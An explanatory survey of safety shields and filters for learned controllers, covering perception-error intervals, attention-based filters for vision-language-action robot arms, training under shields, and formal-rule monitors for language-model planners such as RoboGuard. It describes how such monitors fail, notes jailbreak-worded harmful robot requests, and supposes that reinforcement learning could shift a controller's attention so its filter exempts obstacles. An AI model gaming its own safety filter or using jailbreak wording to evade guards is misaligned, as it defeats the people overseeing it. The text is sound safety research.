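The 95% in the calibration guarantee is an average over pictures, and the mix of pictures depends on where the controller steers. Suppose that 90% of the calibration pictures show the taxiway from near the centre line and 10% from near the edge. The set misses the true state in 1% of the central pictures and 41% of the edge pictures:

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.05

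The calibration is correct, because the set contains the true state in 95% of these pictures. But when a controller keeps to the edge, the set omits the true state 41% of the time. The controller can therefore make the premise of 95% average coverage false, as it can with the average-case premises of some learned environment models.

The calibration pictures in the experiment came from placing the robot at random on the taxiway, but a controller running with a shield produces a different mix of positions. Scarbro and colleagues point out this mismatch, which leaves even the guarantee for a single step unproven. They propose collecting new pictures with the shield running, recalibrating and repeating, but haven't tested whether this process converges. Even if it does, it would have to start again with each new controller.

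### Error rates for each state

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) replaces the average with separate error rates for each true state. For each one, it uses labelled pictures to estimate how often the network reports each possible state. In the example above, the shield would have separate error rates for the centre and the edge, and neither set would change if the controller spent all its time at the edge.

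The estimates come from a limited number of pictures, so each rate gets a confidence interval. If the network recognises a state in 90 out of 100 pictures, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 82% to 95%. The guarantee requires all the intervals to be correct at once, as with Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' transition probabilities, so each has to be wider than a 95% interval.

The shield also uses earlier pictures. It keeps a *belief*, which assigns a probability to every state, and updates it after each command and each report from the network. Because the error rates are intervals, many beliefs are compatible with the same history, so the shield tracks a set that contains all of them. It allows a command only if, under every belief in the set, the probability that the command is permitted in the true state is at least a chosen threshold β.

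Scarbro and Mangal give a small numerical example, retold here with a door. A robot is waiting in front of a door, and driving forward is safe only if the door is open. The shield's beliefs put the probability that it is open between 40% and 60%. The network then reports "open". It gives this report with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 if the door is open, and between 0.2 and 0.4 if it is closed. The lowest probability that the door is open is now

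0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 54%

and the highest is 87%. With β = 0.6, the shield blocks the command to drive. A shield that used only the midpoints of the intervals would calculate 73% and let the robot go. If the network reports "open" again, the lowest probability rises to 67%, and the more cautious shield also allows the command.

The shield should give the second report this weight only if its error is independent of the first one. When a reflection on a glass door makes the network report "open", the next picture from the same spot contains the same reflection. The shield would count one mistake several times and assign a higher probability to the door being open. The intervals don't prevent this, because they describe how often the network is wrong in a given state, not whether its errors tend to repeat from one picture to the next.

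If all the intervals contain the true rates, the machine stays safe for *H* steps with probability at least (βγ)^*H*, where γ is the lowest probability that a command permitted in the true state keeps the machine in the safe set. This formula has the same form as the one for accumulating risk. With β = 0.95 and γ = 1, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for 20 steps is only 36%. To guarantee 99%, β would have to be about 0.9995.

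### What the separate rates repair

Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two ways conditions can differ from the labelled data. If the controller visits some states more often than the data collection did, the error rates for each state remain valid. If the error rates themselves change, for example because it rains or the lens is dirty, the guarantee holds only while the new rates stay within the intervals. The intervals account for the limited number of pictures, but they aren't guaranteed to cover the error rates in rain if the data includes no rain.

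The first kind of change can also be less obvious. A state such as "slightly left of the centre line" covers a range of positions, and the network may be less accurate in some parts of it than in others. Error rates estimated from the labelled pictures average over the whole range, while a controller may always drive in the worst part. It may also drive faster than the vehicle did during data collection, which would blur the pictures. The error rates are independent of the controller only if the state includes everything that affects the network's accuracy. Adding speed, position and lighting to the state would help, but each addition means more error rates to estimate and more states for the shield to track.

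### Blocked commands and computing time

Scarbro and Mangal tested several shields with a trained controller on four simulated tasks. In the taxiing task, the network had 16 possible reports for 16 states, with error rates from a real image-reading network. In the obstacle task, a robot crossed a grid with 50 states but only three possible reports, so that many different positions looked the same. These are the results of 200 runs per shield, each with the setting that led to the fewest failures:

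| Task | What the shield tracks | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Latest report only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| Taxiing | List of possible states | 9% | 91% | 0% |
| Taxiing | One belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Taxiing | Set of beliefs | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Obstacles | Latest report only | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Obstacles | List of possible states | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Obstacles | One belief | 16% | 52.5% | 31.5% |
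| Obstacles | Set of beliefs | 5.5% | 80.5% | 14% |

The shield that tracks a list of possible states comes from earlier work by Carr and other researchers. It doesn't use probabilities, so a state with probability 0.0001 can block a command just as one with probability 0.49 can. In the taxiing task, this ruled out almost every run from the start.

Tracking a set of beliefs reduced failures compared with tracking one belief, but the aircraft still left its limits in 25.5% of runs with β = 0.90. Scarbro and Mangal explain that a shield "cannot recover information that the sensor channel never supplied". With the stricter β = 0.95, which ought to be safer, the set of beliefs failed in 34% of runs, so chance may also account for part of the reduction in failures. A designer who mainly wants the aircraft to finish would choose the single belief, which with β = 0.90 completed 63% of taxiing runs,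 failed in 36% and almost never got stuck.

In the other two tasks, the extra caution was either unnecessary or too restrictive. When a controller balanced a pole on a cart, the reports identified the state so well that every shield that could be run completed at least 97% of runs. In a task with 344 states, a robot had to avoid hitting obstacles and running out of fuel, but its reports did not show whether the tank was empty. The single-belief shield avoided all failures, but only by leaving the robot stuck in 84% of runs. A shield that used just the latest report, with a permissive setting, completed 97% of runs and failed in 3%.

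They also compared their shields with the calibrated sets of 2025, using the simulated taxiing pictures from that work. With the calibrated sets at a target probability of 99.5%, 12.5% of runs failed and 85.5% got stuck. At 95%, no runs got stuck, but 75% failed. With the set of beliefs, 32% failed and 46% got stuck. The comparison assumes that the pictures come from the same source as the calibration data, so it doesn't show which method works better when a controller changes the mix of pictures.

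Updating one belief in the taxiing task took 9.4 microseconds. Updating the set took 83.1 milliseconds, almost 9,000 times as long, because the shield has to solve an optimisation problem for each bound on each state's probability. A car travelling at 10 m/s covers 0.83 metres in that time, and a robot that needs 20 commands a second has only 50 milliseconds for each. For the pole and fuel tasks, the calculation was too slow to run. A faster version that follows up to 500 sample beliefs took 21.2 milliseconds in the taxiing task, but it has no guarantee, since the samples can miss the worst belief.

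Other methods for machines that can't observe their full state also need a lot of computation as the number of states grows. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) reduces this computation by building the shield from smaller parts.

### A filter that reads the controller's attention

A robot arm picking up a cup must be allowed to touch the cup but not the vase beside it. A filter that treats every object as an obstacle would block the task, so the filter must distinguish the target from other objects. Earlier filters used a separate vision-language model to identify the target, but the model is so slow that they ran it only once, before the robot started moving.

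Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, take this information from inside the controller, the vision-language-action model π0.5. Such a network contains many attention heads, which are small components that calculate how much weight each part of the input receives. Park and colleagues recorded every head during four runs and found a few whose weights were concentrated on the object the arm was about to approach. They chose one of these heads and built a filter called KNOWS, which repeats the following cycle:

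1. A separate network outlines the objects in the camera picture and tracks their positions.
2. The filter adds up the head's weights on each object over the last few pictures and divides them by the object's size in the picture.
3. If one object is clearly ahead, it counts as the target and the filter removes it from the list of obstacles. If not, every object stays on the list.
4. A barrier filter changes the controller's command as little as possible to keep the gripper away from everything on the list. If no command achieves this, the arm stops.

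Park and colleagues compared KNOWS with a filter that received the exact position of one obstacle from the simulator at the start and never updated it. Averaged over four groups of tasks, the share of runs with a collision was:

| Obstacle | No filter | Fixed position | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still, close to the target | 88% | 18% | 24% |
| Still, in the arm's path | 77% | 24% | 31% |
| Moving | 76% | 71% | 27% |

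With moving obstacles, KNOWS also raised the share of tasks completed without a collision from about 26% to 56%. Reading the attention head took only 0.8 milliseconds, but the whole filter averaged 49.3 milliseconds, and the robot should receive a command every 50 milliseconds. With an average so close to the deadline, some steps may miss it, which would violate the premise of authority.

The remaining collisions could have come from the elbow, since the filter protects only the gripper, or from the tracker misjudging an object's shape or confusing two objects. Park and colleagues describe their barrier function as a practical safety margin rather than a formal certificate. Their collision rates don't show how often the filter exempted the wrong object.

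### Whether such a filter is still separate

One test of separation is whether a change inside the controller can change which commands the filter allows while the surroundings stay the same. The tank's shield passes because the commands it allows depend only on the water level, the valve and the time since the valve last switched. KNOWS fails because the vase stops counting as an obstacle when the controller's attention moves to it from the cup, even though nothing on the table has changed.

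This matters most when the controller makes a mistake. Suppose someone asks for the cup and the controller reaches for the vase. If the attention head works as intended, its weights are on the vase, so the filter exempts the vase just as the gripper is about to knock it over. More accurate attention readings would make this failure happen more consistently, because they would better identify the object the controller is mistakenly reaching for.

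There is still a reasonable case for the design. The controller's internals determine only which object to exempt, while a separate network supplies the positions and the barrier filter does the arithmetic. When the attention is ambiguous, the filter becomes stricter. The alternative, a vision-language model, is also an opaque network, and its output can be out of date by the time the arm moves. It also identifies the object the instruction refers to, which may not be the one the arm is approaching.

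Park and colleagues found further evidence that the attention is informative. In 80 recorded runs, they measured how strongly the head's weights were concentrated on the correct target early in the run. They then compared successful runs with failed ones in pairs, and the successful run had the higher value in 89% of pairs. A filter could therefore use weak attention to the correct target as a warning, but it would need another source to identify that target.

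A designer could keep most of the benefit and limit the damage with a fixed list of objects that the filter may exempt, drawn up from the instruction before the arm moves. If the list contains only the cup, attention on the vase or on a person's hand has no effect. The controller would still choose which listed objects to exempt, but protection for everything else would depend on the tracker and the barrier filter and no longer on the controller's internals.

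The shield depends on the attention head continuing to carry the right information. Park and colleagues selected the head for one version of π0.5 and left that version's parameters unchanged. After retraining, another head may carry the information, or none may, so engineers would have to repeat the selection with every update. Reinforcement learning with the filter on could cause a worse problem. Exempting an object gives the arm more freedom to move, so if that increases reward, training could shift the head's attention towards whatever is in the way. Experiments with a frozen controller can't show whether this happens.

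## How interventions affect the learned controller's performance

A shield's guarantee can hold regardless of the learned controller, but the shield still affects whether that controller succeeds at its task. Whenever the shield replaces a command, the machine moves differently from how the controller commanded, and the controller has to continue from the resulting state.

In Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, agents trained with a shield performed at least as well as unshielded ones, and most learned better. Vision-language-action models usually get their filter after training, and the results are more mixed.

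### Training under a shield

Suppose the hot water tank contains 95 litres, the controller proposes "open", and the shield keeps the valve closed. The result is good because nothing overflows, but the training algorithm needs a rule for using that result to evaluate the proposal.

One option is to penalise the controller for proposing commands that the shield has to change. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts the distance between the proposed and executed commands from the reward. When the car is travelling at 10 m/s, 15 metres from an obstacle, the barrier filter with γ = 1 requires braking at 2.5 m/s². A controller that proposes holding its speed loses 2.5 points of reward, while one that proposes the required braking loses none. The car moves identically in both cases, so training favours the proposal that needs no correction.

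The other option is to train the controller as if its own proposal had caused what happened after the filter's correction. *FAITH* (2026) does this, with no safety term in the reward. Proposing "open" at 95 litres then earns the same reward as proposing "keep closed", so training does not discourage the controller from proposing "open".

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends training the network that estimates the value of commands on the executed command, because otherwise it assigns outcomes to commands that never reached the machine. This objection no longer applies if the filter is treated as part of the environment. Proposing "open" at 95 litres then has a definite result, a closed valve, which ordinary reinforcement learning can take into account. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training in such a filtered environment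 can produce an optimal safe controller even if the controller has no information about the filter. A filter that blocks safe commands can still lower the best achievable performance.

The shield has to stay in place after training under either option. If the controller got credit for the shield's corrections, it may keep proposing unsafe commands that cause accidents once the shield is removed. At 95 litres, for example, "open" lets in up to 6 litres before the valve may close again, so the tank can overflow. A penalty makes such proposals rarer but doesn't rule them out. In Phan and colleagues' pendulum experiment, the penalised networks proposed no unrecoverable command from any of 1,000 starting states. By the 3/*n* rule from test driving, this shows only that the failure rate is probably below about 0.3% for similar starting states.

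The same caution applies when the number of corrections falls. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) describes training a controller for a drifting vehicle. The filter changed the controller's commands heavily at first and much less later, and training converged faster than without the filter. The controller had clearly adapted, but nobody had proved that it would never need another correction.

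Replacing the shield after training can also worsen the controller's performance. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and operation, because the controller learns to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. If engineers later install a stricter filter, the machine may be safer but worse at its task until they retrain the controller.

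### Corrections that lead to unfamiliar situations

A controller trained on demonstrations has no experience of the filter. Suppose a robot arm has learned from many demonstrations to carry a sponge straight to a basket, and a box now stands in the way. The filter prevents a collision by pushing the arm upwards or sideways. The cameras then show a view that appears in none of the demonstrations, so the network's next command is unreliable. The arm stays safe, but the sponge may never reach the basket.

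AEGIS, a safety filter that can be added to an existing vision-language-action model without retraining, sometimes drove the robot arm to heights that the training data rarely covered. There the model behaved erratically and failed to return to its task. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this "safety-induced distribution shift" in *VLSA*.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, measured this effect on a real Franka Panda arm and tested a remedy called InteR-VLA. The arm had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer, and an obstacle blocked the shortest path in every run. The filter located the obstacle with cameras, enclosed it and the gripper in ellipsoids, and used a barrier condition to keep the ellipsoids apart. Huang and colleagues trained two models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on 50 ordinary demonstrations plus 150 more of one of these kinds:

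- *Normal* demonstrations go straight to the goal, with obstacles in view but not in the way.
- *Diverse* demonstrations contain no obstacles but take different routes, such as a curve or a path further to the left.
- *Avoidance* demonstrations pass above, to the left or to the right of an obstacle that blocks the path.

The table gives the share of 20 runs in which the arm completed its task:

| Task and model | Normal, no filter | Normal, filter | Diverse, filter | Avoidance, filter |
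|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

Without the filter, the arm collided in every run, so none of its successes was safe. With the filter, it collided in none of 240 runs. But the filter alone reduced π0.5's successes to one in 20 on both tasks. Varied demonstrations restored them, although the total number was the same.

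Adding only 50 demonstrations instead of 150 still raised π0.5's success rate on the sponge task to 50% when they showed diverse routes and 60% when they showed avoidance, compared with 5% when they were normal. The benefit also carried over between tasks. A model trained on 100 avoidance demonstrations with the sponge and 100 normal demonstrations with the drawer closed the drawer in 65% of runs.

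Huang and colleagues explain this with a distance *d* between the situations in the training data and those the arm reaches under the filter. Let *p*₀ be the distribution of situations in the normal demonstrations, *p*ₙ that in the new ones, and *p*ₛ that under the filter. If a fraction β of the data is new, the distance of the combined data from *p*ₛ is at most

(1 − β) · *d*(*p*₀, *p*ₛ) + β · *d*(*p*ₙ, *p*ₛ)

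In the main experiment, β was 150/200 = 0.75. If the new demonstrations are closer to the filtered runs than the normal demonstrations are, adding them brings the whole set closer to those runs. Nobody can check this condition in advance, because *p*ₛ depends on the controller, the filter and the surroundings. The proof also treats *p*ₛ as fixed, but retraining changes the controller's proposals and therefore where the filter moves the arm, so the experiments support the method more strongly than the theorem does.

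Training on varied demonstrations did not make the filter unnecessary. When Huang and colleagues removed it in the sponge task, π0.5 avoided collisions in 80% of runs after diverse training and in 65% after avoidance training. With unfamiliar obstacles, the rates fell to 50% and 35%.

Alternatively, the filter can brake the arm but always keep it on the demonstrated path. The controller then stays in familiar situations, but as Huang and colleagues point out, the arm can't get around an obstacle on the path.

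### Filter results on vision-language-action models

Controllers that complete more tasks aren't necessarily safer. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) compared models without filters on simulated household tasks. Success rates ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but the share of safe runs stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%, and nearly half of all successful runs were unsafe.

In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to teach safety through training. They provide 19,664 collision-free demonstrations and a benchmark of 75 tasks, some of which require the arm to avoid a human hand. More diverse training led to safer movements, but poor trajectories and misunderstood instructions still limited success. The benchmark compares models, but it doesn't compare performance with and without a safety filter.

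Most filters have instead been tested on SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark that Hu and colleagues built for AEGIS. It has 16 tasks for a Franka Panda arm, with an obstacle either near the target or in the arm's path, and a full test takes 1,600 runs. All the filters below corrected π0.5:

- AEGIS uses a vision-language model to name the most critical obstacle and protects only the gripper.
- Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, also protect the wrist and forearm, and track a moving obstacle from camera images.
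- Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, protect the whole arm and any object it holds. They compute the barrier function from a map of occupied space.
- English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, protect the gripper by correcting the movement while the model is still generating it.

| Filter | Robot and hazard | Obstacle position | Collisions without → with filter | Task success without → with filter |
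|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Simulated arm, still obstacle | Perceived | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | Simulated arm, still obstacle | Perceived | 83.4% → 27.0% | 60.0% → 60.3% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | Simulated arm, mostly moving obstacles | Perceived | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | Real SO-101 arm, obstacle moved by hand | Perceived | 11 of 16 → 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 → 11 of 16 |
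| Wilkinson and colleagues | Simulated arm, still obstacle | Perceived without noise, identity given | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% |
| English and colleagues | Simulated arm, still obstacle | Given by the simulator | 81.3% → 17.2% | 50.9% → 81.6% |

The two figures within a cell are comparable, but figures from different rows are less comparable because the papers count collisions and successes differently. *WBAG* (2026), another filter for the whole body and held objects, measures safety across every eligible object that the arm doesn't need to touch for its task, not just the designated obstacle.

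None of these filters eliminated collisions. Hu and colleagues' proof assumes that the ellipsoids fully enclose the gripper and the obstacle. They attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors, though the unprotected parts of the arm also hit things. If no command satisfies all its constraints, Agarwal and Raghunathan's system sends the controller's original command, so the fallback premise is false in those cases.

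### Why success rises in some tasks and falls in others

Preventing a collision can help with the task, because an obstacle the arm knocks over may hide the target. But the correction can lead the controller into unfamiliar situations. In Hu and colleagues' tests with the gripper free to rotate, the success rate rose in three of the four groups of tasks. It fell from 54.3% to 46.3% in the group with the longest tasks, where the arm has more opportunities to go off course.

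Wilkinson and colleagues also ran AEGIS under their own rules, so their figures allow a fairer comparison between protecting the gripper and protecting the whole arm. Their rates imply the following outcomes:

| Outcome | No filter | AEGIS, gripper only | Whole arm and held object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed without a collision | 18.3% | 54.4% | 52.1% |
| Completed with a collision | 30.8% | 13.7% | 3.4% |
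| Failed without a collision | 4.8% | 18.6% | 39.1% |
| Failed with a collision | 46.1% | 13.3% | 5.4% |

Both filters roughly tripled the share of runs that were successful and safe. Protecting the whole arm instead of the gripper prevented many more collisions but didn't increase that share, because it mostly replaced collisions with safe failures. Agarwal and Raghunathan found a similar pattern when they compared the two with everything else held fixed. Collisions fell from 31.3% to 25.2%, but neither overall success nor safe success changed significantly.

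The controller's next commands may also be out of date after a correction. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's system, π0.5 issues ten commands at a time, and the filter changes about a quarter of all commands. The model gets no information about these changes until it computes the next batch.

A change to the controller that seems harmless can therefore reduce performance once a filter is active. Agarwal and Raghunathan tested a faster version of π0.5 that generates movements in fewer steps. In one test with a moving obstacle and no filter, the faster version performed about as well as the original. With the filter, success fell by 4.2 percentage points, a statistically significant difference, while the collision rate hardly changed.

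### Correcting a movement while the model generates it

π0.5 generates its batch of commands by starting from random numbers and refining them in ten steps. AEGIS corrects each command only after this process is complete, and considers only the next movement. English and colleagues intervene after every refinement step. A program predicts the gripper's path over the whole batch and finds the smallest change that satisfies the barrier condition along it. The model then refines the corrected batch further, so it can adapt the rest of the movement to the detour.

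The method also applies a correction after the last refinement step, so the model can't undo it. The constraint therefore stays outside the network, although the method needs access to the generation process and works only with models that generate movements through such refinement steps.

On the longest tasks, English and colleagues report 76.8% success for their method, compared with 43.8% for AEGIS. This is promising, but the comparison isn't fair. They gave their method the exact obstacle positions, whereas their AEGIS figures match those Hu and colleagues published for a system that had to perceive the obstacles. The time limits also seem to differ. Hu and colleagues stopped runs after 300 steps in the group of tasks with varied target objects, but English and colleagues report an average of 484 steps for one set of runs in that group. Some of the improvement may come from knowing the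 exact obstacle positions and having more time.

### Safety without progress

A machine that never moves satisfies most safety rules, so a low collision rate means little unless the machine also does its job. A machine is in *deadlock* when it can't make further progress. Suppose an arm is directly in front of a box and the controller keeps proposing to move forward. The closest safe command may be to stop. One step later, the arm, the box and the proposal are unchanged, so the filter stops the arm again.

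A filter that only prevents collisions can't resolve this, because it has no information about the goal. Wilkinson and colleagues observed a related failure in which the filter correctly blocked the model from touching an object, but the model kept trying to pick up that wrong object.

A shield can at least keep the machine out of states where progress is impossible. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* lets both the assumptions and the guarantees of a specification include conditions that must come true again and again. The winning region then contains only states from which some strategy can keep fulfilling them.

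The paper's main example is a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water has been high, and it must stay off after methane has appeared, because it could cause an explosion. The designers assume that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules contradict each other and no permitted command remains. The method then repairs the specification:

1. A checker detects the failed assumption and pauses the controller.
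2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they allow what has happened.
3. A synthesis program tests whether any shield can still satisfy all the guarantees.
4. If none can, the synthesis program produces a strategy by which the environment would win, and the learning program uses it to weaken the guarantees.

After the repair, the pump has to run after high water only if there is no methane. The designers also want high water to be cleared eventually every time it occurs. No shield can ensure this if the methane may stay forever, so they assume that periods of two steps without methane keep recurring. Without this check, they might not have noticed that the shield depends on such periods.

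In the experiment, agents were trained while the original assumption held and tested when it didn't. Agents with the repaired shield satisfied the repaired rules in every test. Those with a fixed shield that let commands through whenever the rules conflicted never satisfied the repaired rules, although their average reward was similar. Two methods that trained agents to respect the rules without a shield succeeded throughout training but in only 1% of tests.

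These results measure compliance with weaker rules than the original ones. The repaired specification lets the water rise for as long as methane is present, and no person has to approve the change before it takes effect. Such a repair could therefore make the specification premise false. The mine also keeps filling with water while the program computes a new shield, and according to the paper, repairs may be slow for large specifications.

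The repaired shield keeps progress possible but doesn't enforce it. For example, if a robot must keep returning to its charging station, the shield stops it from driving down a ramp it can't climb back up, but may let it stand forever at the bottom of a ramp it can climb. Anand and colleagues' shield also raises the probability of commands that lead to progress.

### What caution costs a team

Shields can be especially restrictive when several robots share a space without communicating. Suppose two robots stand on opposite sides of an empty cell, and each can enter it or wait. Three of the four combinations are safe, since the robots collide only if both enter. But each robot chooses without information about the other's choice, so their shields can't both allow "enter". The same robot must always wait, which leaves only two of the three safe combinations.

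Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, tested two shields for teams of robots on small grids. Each robot could observe only the cells within a certain radius and the rough direction of its target. The cautious shield often made the robots stay where they were. The permissive one distinguished between situations according to what the robots observed, which let it allow more moves. These are the results on a grid of four by four cells with nine obstacles, where the robots chose randomly among the moves available to them:

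| Robots and radius of view | All arrived, no shield | All arrived, cautious shield | All arrived, permissive shield | Permissive shield had no safe move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two robots, 2 cells | 27.3% | 5.1% | 92.9% | 0% |
| Two robots, no view | 27.3% | 4.6% | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| Three robots, 2 cells | 3.1% | 0.9% | 53.3% | 2.2% |
| Three robots, 1 cell | 3.1% | 0.6% | 25.6% | 41.4% |

Without a shield, 72.7% of runs with two robots and 96.9% of runs with three ended in a collision. The cautious and permissive shields both prevented every collision, but fewer teams reached their targets with the cautious shield than with no shield. The permissive shield worked much better when the robots could observe more of the grid, because it then had to account for fewer possible situations.

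Yang and Yoshida also trained two robots on a grid of three by three cells. The teams that reached their targets most often had either trained under the permissive shield or trained without a shield and received the permissive one afterwards. Adding a shield late was probably harmless here because the grid is so small that the robots could encounter most situations during training. A robot arm trained on a few hundred demonstrations will not have encountered most of the situations it could face.

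## Formal rules for language-model planners and software agents

A program can tell from coordinates alone whether two of Yang and Yoshida's robots share a cell, but not whether a household robot is breaking the rule "never carry a hot liquid over a person". Designers need rules like this when the learned part is a planner, usually a large language model that turns an instruction into a list of steps such as "go to the kitchen, pick up the mug, go to the sofa". Ready-made skills then carry out the steps. The list is short and readable, so a program can check it before the robot moves if someone has turned the rule into a formula.

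### A hot drink in symbols

The formula needs three symbols, each of which is either true or false at any moment:

- *carry*: the gripper holds a container of liquid
- *hot*: the liquid is hot
- *over*: the container is above a person

With G for "at every step" and ¬ for "not", the rule becomes

G ¬(*carry* ∧ *hot* ∧ *over*)

The rest of the method is the same as for the water tank. A monitor blocks any step that could make all three symbols true at once. If the description of how the symbols can change is correct, including when people move, one can prove that the robot never breaks the formula.

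That proof covers only the symbols. Suppose the designer defines *hot* as "above 50 °C", and an infrared sensor measures the outside of an insulated mug. The surface is at 35 °C while the coffee inside is at 80 °C, so the symbol *hot* is false, and the robot carries the coffee over someone's lap without violating the formula. A more accurate sensor wouldn't help, because this one measures the surface correctly. The definition is wrong, which makes the specification premise false. If the surface had been at 80 °C and the sensor had read 35 °C, the state premise would have been false instead, as with the tank's faulty gauge.

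Even with perfect symbols, the formula may not match what the designer wanted. It lets the robot swing the coffee past a child's face as long as the mug isn't above the child, and carry a hot iron over anyone, because an iron isn't a liquid. It also prevents the robot from handing tea to someone in bed if the only route passes over their legs. The designer probably wanted to keep the robot from burning people, but "burn" is much harder to define with sensors than "over".

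Adding conditions to a formula also adds ways to miss a danger. The monitor blocks a step only if all three symbols are true, so a single wrong "false" can let the robot carry hot coffee over someone's legs. If each symbol is wrongly false in 1% of dangerous moments, and the errors are independent, the monitor misses about 3% of those moments (1 − 0.99³). A designer could remove one source of error by dropping *hot* and treating every liquid as hot, but the monitor would then also stop the robot from carrying cold water over anyone's legs.

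| What has to be true | How people can establish it |
|---|---|
| The sentence covers the harm they want to prevent | Judgement and experience |
| The formula means the same as the sentence | Review by someone who can read the logic |
| The symbols match the world | Tests that measure error rates |
| The robot's actions satisfy the formula | Proof |

### Translating rules and checking the result

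Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, built a monitor that enforces formal rules on a language-model planner. A designer writes the rules in English, a language model translates each one into temporal logic, and an expert checks the formulas. A program combines the formulas into one finite state machine and uses it to test every step the planner proposes. If a step would break a rule, the monitor blocks it and sends the planner an explanation, and the planner tries again.

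The expert checks the formulas because small differences in them matter. Yang and colleagues' formula for "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge" uses the operator U ("until") to require that the robot not hold the pie until the fish is in the fridge. In standard temporal logic, U also requires the fish to get there eventually, which the English sentence doesn't. For a similar rule about visiting a bookshelf before a bedside table, they use the weaker operator W, which has no such requirement. Longer formulas are harder to check by eye. The rule "you can visit hallway at most three times" becomes a formula in which the hallway appears 13 times.

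The monitor was tested with GPT-4 as the planner on 20 simulated household tasks, each with up to five rules. One set of rules concerned only the order in which the robot visited rooms, and the other also concerned objects.

| Planner | Safe runs, rooms | Tasks completed, rooms | Safe runs, objects | Tasks completed, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 38% | 90% | 30% | 94% |
| Rules in the planner's instructions | 56% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
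| Monitor, unchecked formulas | 84% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| Monitor, formulas checked by experts | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

The simulator supplied the monitor with each object's location and whether it was open or switched on, so the symbols were correct by design. The 100% result therefore confirms the step that was proved. The lower figures for unchecked formulas show that mistranslation made the robot less safe and stopped it from finishing some tasks.

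On a real Spot robot with up to ten rules per task, every run with the monitor was safe, compared with 34% of runs when the planner had the rules only in its instructions. With more than five rules, none of the instruction-only runs was safe. Newer language models would probably follow the rules more often than the GPT-4 of 2023, but that still wouldn't guarantee safety. Yang and colleagues assumed correct formulas and no mechanical failures, so the test doesn't measure how often those assumptions fail.

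### A language model that writes the rules

An expert can't check a new formula every time a robot enters an unfamiliar building. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) therefore assigns this work to a second language model. In the paper's system, RoboGuard, the designer writes a few general rules in ordinary language. The experiments used three: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.

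While the robot is running, the second model receives these rules, a list of the robot's possible actions and the robot's current map of places and objects. It reasons step by step about how each rule applies and writes formulas about specific actions, such as going to a particular region. It never receives the user's instructions, so they can't lead it to drop a rule. A program then checks the planner's proposal against the formulas and replaces the proposal if it breaks one.

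In one run, the user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard produced no restrictions and let the robot explore. Once the robot found someone, RoboGuard added a formula that prevented it from driving into them.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on seven harmful tasks, each in ten wordings and three kinds of surroundings. When the wording was designed to overcome the planner's own refusals, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that went ahead from 92.3% to 2.3%. The robot could still do all ten harmless tasks. On a real wheeled robot, none of 35 such harmful requests succeeded. By the 3/*n* rule from test driving, this rules out only failure rates above about 9%, and the requests were variations on the same seven tasks.

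The final plan is proven to always satisfy the formulas, so the remaining failures came from formulas that were wrong or missing. Some tests, for example, required the second model to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. In a comparison in an office setting, unsafe plans went ahead in 4.3% of cases. This rose to 12.8% when the model had to write formulas without reasoning first, and to 25.7% with more randomness in its output. The enforcement step was the same each time, so the increases came from worse formulas.

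RoboGuard therefore makes part of the specification depend on an opaque network. In the experiments, the planner and the rule writer both used GPT-4o, so one blind spot can affect both, as can happen when a controller and its shield share a perception network. The experiments don't show how often this happens, but using a different model to write the rules would help test it.

RoboGuard's map records which objects are near which regions, so a formula can forbid driving to the sofa with the hot drink. To forbid holding the drink above someone's lap, the formula would need symbols for heights and arm positions. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that their logic may be unsuitable where safety depends critically on the physics of the movement.

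### Rules for software agents

A software agent is a language model that acts through programs, for example by running commands, sending emails or transferring money. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a small language in which users write rules for such agents and for robots and cars. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response.

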